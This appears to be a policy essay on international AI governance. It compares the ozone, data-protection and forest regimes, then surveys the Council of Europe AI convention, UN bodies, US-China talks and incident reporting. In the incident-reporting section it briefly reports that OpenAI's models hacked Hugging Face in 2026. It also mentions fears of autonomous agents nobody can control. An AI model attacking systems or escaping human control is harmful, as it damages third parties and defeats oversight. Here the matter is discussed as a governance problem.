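In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on a non-binding research plan in 1977 and a treaty, the Vienna Convention, in 1985. The convention mainly required its parties to cooperate on research and share information, and it did not limit any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set limits, requiring richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

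The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used few CFCs ten extra years to meet its limits. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers. China and India still held back because switching to other chemicals would cost them money. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and both joined within two years. Members report each year how many tonnes of CFCs they have produced, imported and exported.

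Data protection principles were non-binding before they became law. The Council of Europe adopted two non-binding resolutions on computerised records in 1973 and 1974, and the OECD adopted its privacy guidelines in 1980. In January 1981 the Council of Europe opened Convention 108 for signature. The convention made similar principles binding, such as using personal data only for the purpose for which an organisation collected it, and took effect in 1985 after five countries ratified it. A 1995 EU directive did more to spread such laws. It generally allowed companies to send personal data only to countries that protected it adequately, so any country that wanted to process European customers' data had a commercial reason to pass a law. The United States accepted the OECD guidelines but never joined the convention.

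Rich countries went to the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992 hoping for a treaty on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused. They regarded forests as a national resource and objected that countries that had cut down their own forests were asking others to preserve theirs without paying for it. Governments settled for a set of explicitly non-binding principles. They have kept negotiating since, from 2000 in a permanent UN forum, and adopted another non-binding text in 2007.

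| | Ozone | Data protection | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state had to do | Cut named chemicals by set dates | Pass and apply a law | Manage forests sustainably, as it saw fit |
| How others could check | Annual figures on production and trade | Read the law and follow complaints | Satellites, but no agreed limit to check against |
| Substitutes | New chemicals within a few years | Hardly needed, since firms could keep using data | Little that replaced income from timber and farmland |
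| Payment | A fund from 1990 | None, but easier access to European data | Promised only in general terms |
| Leading states | The United States pressed for cuts | European states led without the United States | Major forest countries opposed a treaty |

These three cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but they rule out some simple answers. The forest case shows that being able to observe conduct is not enough, since anyone with satellite images can see a forest shrink. American support is not always necessary, because data protection spread without it. Money mattered in the ozone case, but only alongside a precise duty, so the fund's managers knew what they were paying for.

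### Where the comparison with AI fails

One useful similarity between frontier AI and CFCs is that a handful of companies make most of the supply, but the two have little else in common. An inspector can count tonnes of a chemical, but two models that used the same amount of compute can have very different capabilities. A model is also a file that people can copy across a border in minutes.

CFCs also had substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a safety method that made a model much less dangerous without making it slower, more expensive or less capable. Developers have only partial methods of this kind. Both leading AI states also want the best models for their armed forces, whereas CFCs had no comparable military value.

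Data protection is a better comparison for some uses of AI. A country can protect its residents from a biased hiring program even if its neighbour does nothing, just as it can protect their medical records. That approach doesn't work for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the outbreak could start anywhere. Rules on using AI could therefore spread one country at a time through laws and access to markets, while rules on frontier models need the participation of the few states that have frontier developers.

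AI negotiations look uncomfortably similar to the forest talks, in which governments disagreed over sovereignty and over who would pay. The AI texts of 2026 respect sovereignty and leave funding to voluntary contributions.

### What has passed from one AI text to another

Some wording on AI has already moved into more binding instruments. China and Russia supported the OECD's AI principles through the G20 in 2019, but this did not make the principles more binding.

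In November 2023, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to cover any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, both from 2024, use the same words. The European Commission's original proposal for the Act had defined AI by a list of programming techniques, which would have become outdated quickly. The OECD definition has legal force in the Act, because a company whose software falls outside it has no duties under the Act's rules for AI systems.

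A shared definition makes laws easier to compare and allows a company to use one inventory of its AI systems in several countries, but it imposes no duties.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only AI treaty of this breadth. The Council's members drafted it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States (TRT World, *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*). Bosnia and Herzegovina became the 18th signatory in December 2025 (CADE, *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention*, 2025). Armenia and Albania signed in 2026 (Dutch government treaty database, Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), bringing the total to at least 20.

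The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. As of September, no one else had ratified it and it was not in force, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. EU countries appear to have left ratification to the Union. If so, the three will have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine.

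Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting human rights as soon as they sign. They may be slower to ratify, because once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will interpret it and monitor how members apply it. Signing still obliges a government not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

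Two years is not long for a treaty to take effect. Convention 108, which also needed five ratifications, took more than four and a half. The AI convention's content is a better reason for modest expectations. Each party can either apply the convention's duties to private companies or address the risks from them through other suitable measures, and national defence is outside its scope. Even in full force, the convention would not oblige anyone to test a frontier model before release.

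The UN's AI institutions also began as proposals in non-binding texts. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) traces them to *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report in which the Secretary-General called for stronger global governance of new technologies. He appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023, and in September 2024 it recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments promised both in the Global Digital Compact that month and created them eleven months later through resolution 79/325. By July 2026, the panel had published a report and the dialogue had met.

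That was quick by UN standards, partly because states did not have to accept new rules or costs. The dialogue does not negotiate, and Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. Principles, definitions and meetings have all carried over from one AI text to the next, but no promise about testing frontier models has yet moved from a declaration into a treaty.

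### One package or several

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, want governments to combine scattered efforts in one "Global AI Governance Roadmap". Its six annexes would include a common framework for testing frontier models, a scheme for access to computing power, and a mechanism for making national rules compatible. Camelli and de Mooij argue that work on climate, migration and health advanced only when governments gathered separate initiatives into a single agreement.

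The examples are less encouraging. The 2018 migration compact is non-binding, and the United States refused to take part. When governments adopted the pandemic agreement in 2025, they postponed its hardest annex, on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines. The main attraction of a package is that it allows trades between states that want different things, but it also lets a government that dislikes one annex hold up the other five. Since the dialogue doesn't negotiate, the General Assembly or some other body would have to adopt the result.

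Governments can also pursue the parts separately. Five routes are open, and they differ a good deal in what they would ask of states.

### A common evidence base

The easiest way for states to turn declarations into shared commitments is to agree on facts. The UN's scientific panel and the *International AI Safety Report* already review much the same research, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and has co-chaired the panel. Neither currently commits governments to anything. A firmer arrangement would require states to fund the panel, give it data on serious incidents, and respond publicly to its findings by a deadline.

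The Montreal Protocol requires its members to have experts review the science on ozone at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without a new round of ratifications. An AI agreement could work similarly if governments committed to the principle of testing and adjusted the threshold above which it applies as evidence emerged. Because AI changes so quickly, a clause allowing these adjustments may be more useful than a detailed list of tests.

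The main obstacle is that American companies hold most of the test results, and the panel, whose appointment Washington opposed, can't compel them to share. Evidence also doesn't settle who should bear the burden. Governments have had a joint scientific panel on climate since 1988 and have spent most of the time since arguing over who should cut emissions.

### Shared standards and incident reports

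A technical standard can gain legal weight without a new AI treaty. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members that write technical regulations for products must generally base them on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. If engineers agreed on an international standard for testing medical AI, a government that required something quite different of importers might have to justify itself in a trade dispute. Governments would be committed to using the same tests, and perhaps to accepting each other's results. It is much less clear how far these rules cover AI services used over the internet.

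Reporting incidents would be harder for governments, because they would have to admit failures. The World Internet Conference cites data from an OECD monitor in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news stories, so some of the increase comes from growing press interest. A duty to report incidents using common categories would give a much better count.

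There is a good precedent in nuclear power. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not at first warn its neighbours. By September governments had agreed on a treaty that requires them to notify others of an accident whose radiation may cross borders, and it took effect the next month. They moved fast because they had just seen the harm that silence could do, and because sending a notice takes little effort.

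For AI, it is difficult to decide which incidents a duty to notify should cover. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the team, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Defenders everywhere would want to know about such an attack, but a duty that applied only to harm across borders, like the nuclear one, might not have covered it because both companies are based in the United States.

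At the same Security Council meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Companies may support this more than governments do, because an intelligence agency that finds a weakness in a rival's AI systems may prefer to exploit it secretly.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency this month and hopes to use it to advance common standards for AI. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants rich countries to agree on an AI "pact" at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Greek outlet Enikos (2026), which cites Politico. Officials expect private talks first and no real move in Miami. One person familiar with the plan described it as almost a "coalition of the willing". Few people know what the pact would contain, and Burnham would need both the United States and China to accept it.

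### The talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between only the United States and China could cover most frontier developers. The two governments talked officially about AI once under President Joe Biden, in 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls the attempt "shambolic" in Hass and Edelman (2026), *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast, because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed until Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between governments, according to *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, an AFP report in The Standard.

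In September the US and Chinese leaders agreed in Washington on talks about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for AI-related incidents, with the next round due in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). China's commerce ministry counted a meeting in New York that week as the first in the dialogue, Roytburg reports, but the American side described the November talks as the inaugural ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

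On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest account of the agenda, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails".

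| 2026 | What was announced | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | A dialogue between governments | The agenda |
| September, Washington | Talks on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | When the channel opens, what justifies using it, what each side must share |
| November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military operations | What counts as major; how either side could check |
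| 20 November, Washington | "Joint guardrails" | What they are, when they start and how they would apply |

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) lists the gaps in the September agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describe the gaps in the November announcements. As of early December, the two governments have a dialogue and several understandings but no detailed commitment. The military understanding, as Bessent describes it, is especially undemanding. Hardly any government would launch a major operation without a person deciding to, and a drone picking its own target need not count as a major operation.

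The incident channel could matter if the two sides defined when to use it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A 1971 agreement then obliged each to notify the other immediately of certain nuclear accidents, such as one that might lead to a detonation. Without such an obligation, a channel works only when both sides choose to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

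R. David Edelman, Hass's guest on the podcast, says such talks depend on mutual interest rather than trust. Both governments fear that terrorists or criminals will get AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bessent has suggested that later rounds could cover those dangers, along with autonomous agents that nobody can control.

Chips are the main obstacle. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* presents the warmth in Shenzhen partly as a Chinese effort to stop further controls. If China wants chips in exchange for cooperating on safety, and the United States won't sell them, the talks could stall even if both fear the same dangers.

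Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in Shenzhen, the same week he announced the guardrails with Xi. The two positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two governments. China calls the bilateral dialogue an important pathway but still wants the UN at the centre.

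Other countries would have no say in such a deal, though they might be able to join it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, then opened it to all states, and more than 100 signed. A rule on frontier models could spread the same way. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month, the next chance to fill in the right-hand column of the table.

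### Duties in return for access

Developing countries would gain more from an agreement that linked duties to assistance. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the principle that a state's duties should match its ability to meet them. Its main example is the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which is based on "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that every state is responsible but richer states must do more.

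Kyoto is also a warning. It gave binding targets only to richer countries, and the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that left developing countries without commitments. The United States never ratified it. The Montreal Protocol is a better model because developing countries had duties too, only later and with money to meet them. An AI agreement along those lines might look like this (the terms are invented):

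| | From the start | Later | In return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI states | Outside tests of frontier models; incident reports | Stricter tests as methods improve | The same duties for their main rival |
| Middle powers | Incident reports | Outside tests once a national company passes a compute threshold | Test results; a share in joint evaluation teams |
| Adopter states | An office that receives and passes on warnings | Checks on AI in hospitals and public services, after ten years | Guaranteed access to models and compute; trained staff |

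The groups would have to be based on AI capacity rather than income. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries, including China, ten extra years to comply, so copying its rule would give one of the two leading AI states the same delay.

A schedule would also help with the disagreement between "capacity before compliance" and safety from the start. When the ozone treaty's members set up their fund, they accepted that developing countries' ability to meet their duties would depend on receiving the money, so both sides had something to lose if the other defaulted. In the UN roadmap, by contrast, Camelli and de Mooij suggest a *voluntary* trust fund or credit scheme for access to AI. This is probably realistic, but an adopter state that accepted a duty in exchange would be relying on donations.

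Guaranteed access is the hardest part, because the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to cut off other countries' access, which it used in June with two Anthropic models. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", but it is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to that in writing. A narrower guarantee might be possible, such as a notice period before a cut-off, with an exception for emergencies. The notice period would give a hospital, for example, time to move its records and switch to another model.

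Some diplomats would like an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects it. Edelman doubts that the model fits. International organisations would be slower than national governments, which already struggle to keep up with AI, and private companies built AI, so states don't have the control over it that they had over nuclear weapons. The IAEA's inspectors can also measure uranium and plutonium, whereas an AI agency would first have to decide what its inspectors should look for.

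### Pledges on a single issue

Governments could also pick one harm that they all condemn, and sexual images of children are the obvious candidate. A United Nations protocol of 2000, which both the United States and China have ratified, already obliges states to criminalise such images and defines them as representations "by whatever means". A pledge could commit governments to apply their laws to AI-generated images and to make developers test, before release, whether image models can produce them. The tests would be fairly easy to specify, and no country's economy depends on models that can produce these images.

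Agreement beyond that core would be harder. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child, on free speech grounds, so American law may not cover everything that other countries would want to ban. Governments also differ over age limits for chatbots and over whether companies should scan private messages. Even so, the New Delhi Declaration surprisingly omits the subject, though people at the summit were discussing it. A host that wanted one firm clause could start with this subject.

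A child-safety pledge would not address the dangers of frontier models. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that governments start instead with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system.

States have already accepted most of the first step. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons however a state makes them, and a binding Security Council resolution of 2004 requires every government to stop private groups from acquiring them. An AI pledge could also require developers to test whether their models would help someone acquire such weapons. The sequence is most likely to stop at verification, since the convention's members still have no system for inspecting one another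 more than 50 years after agreeing on it.
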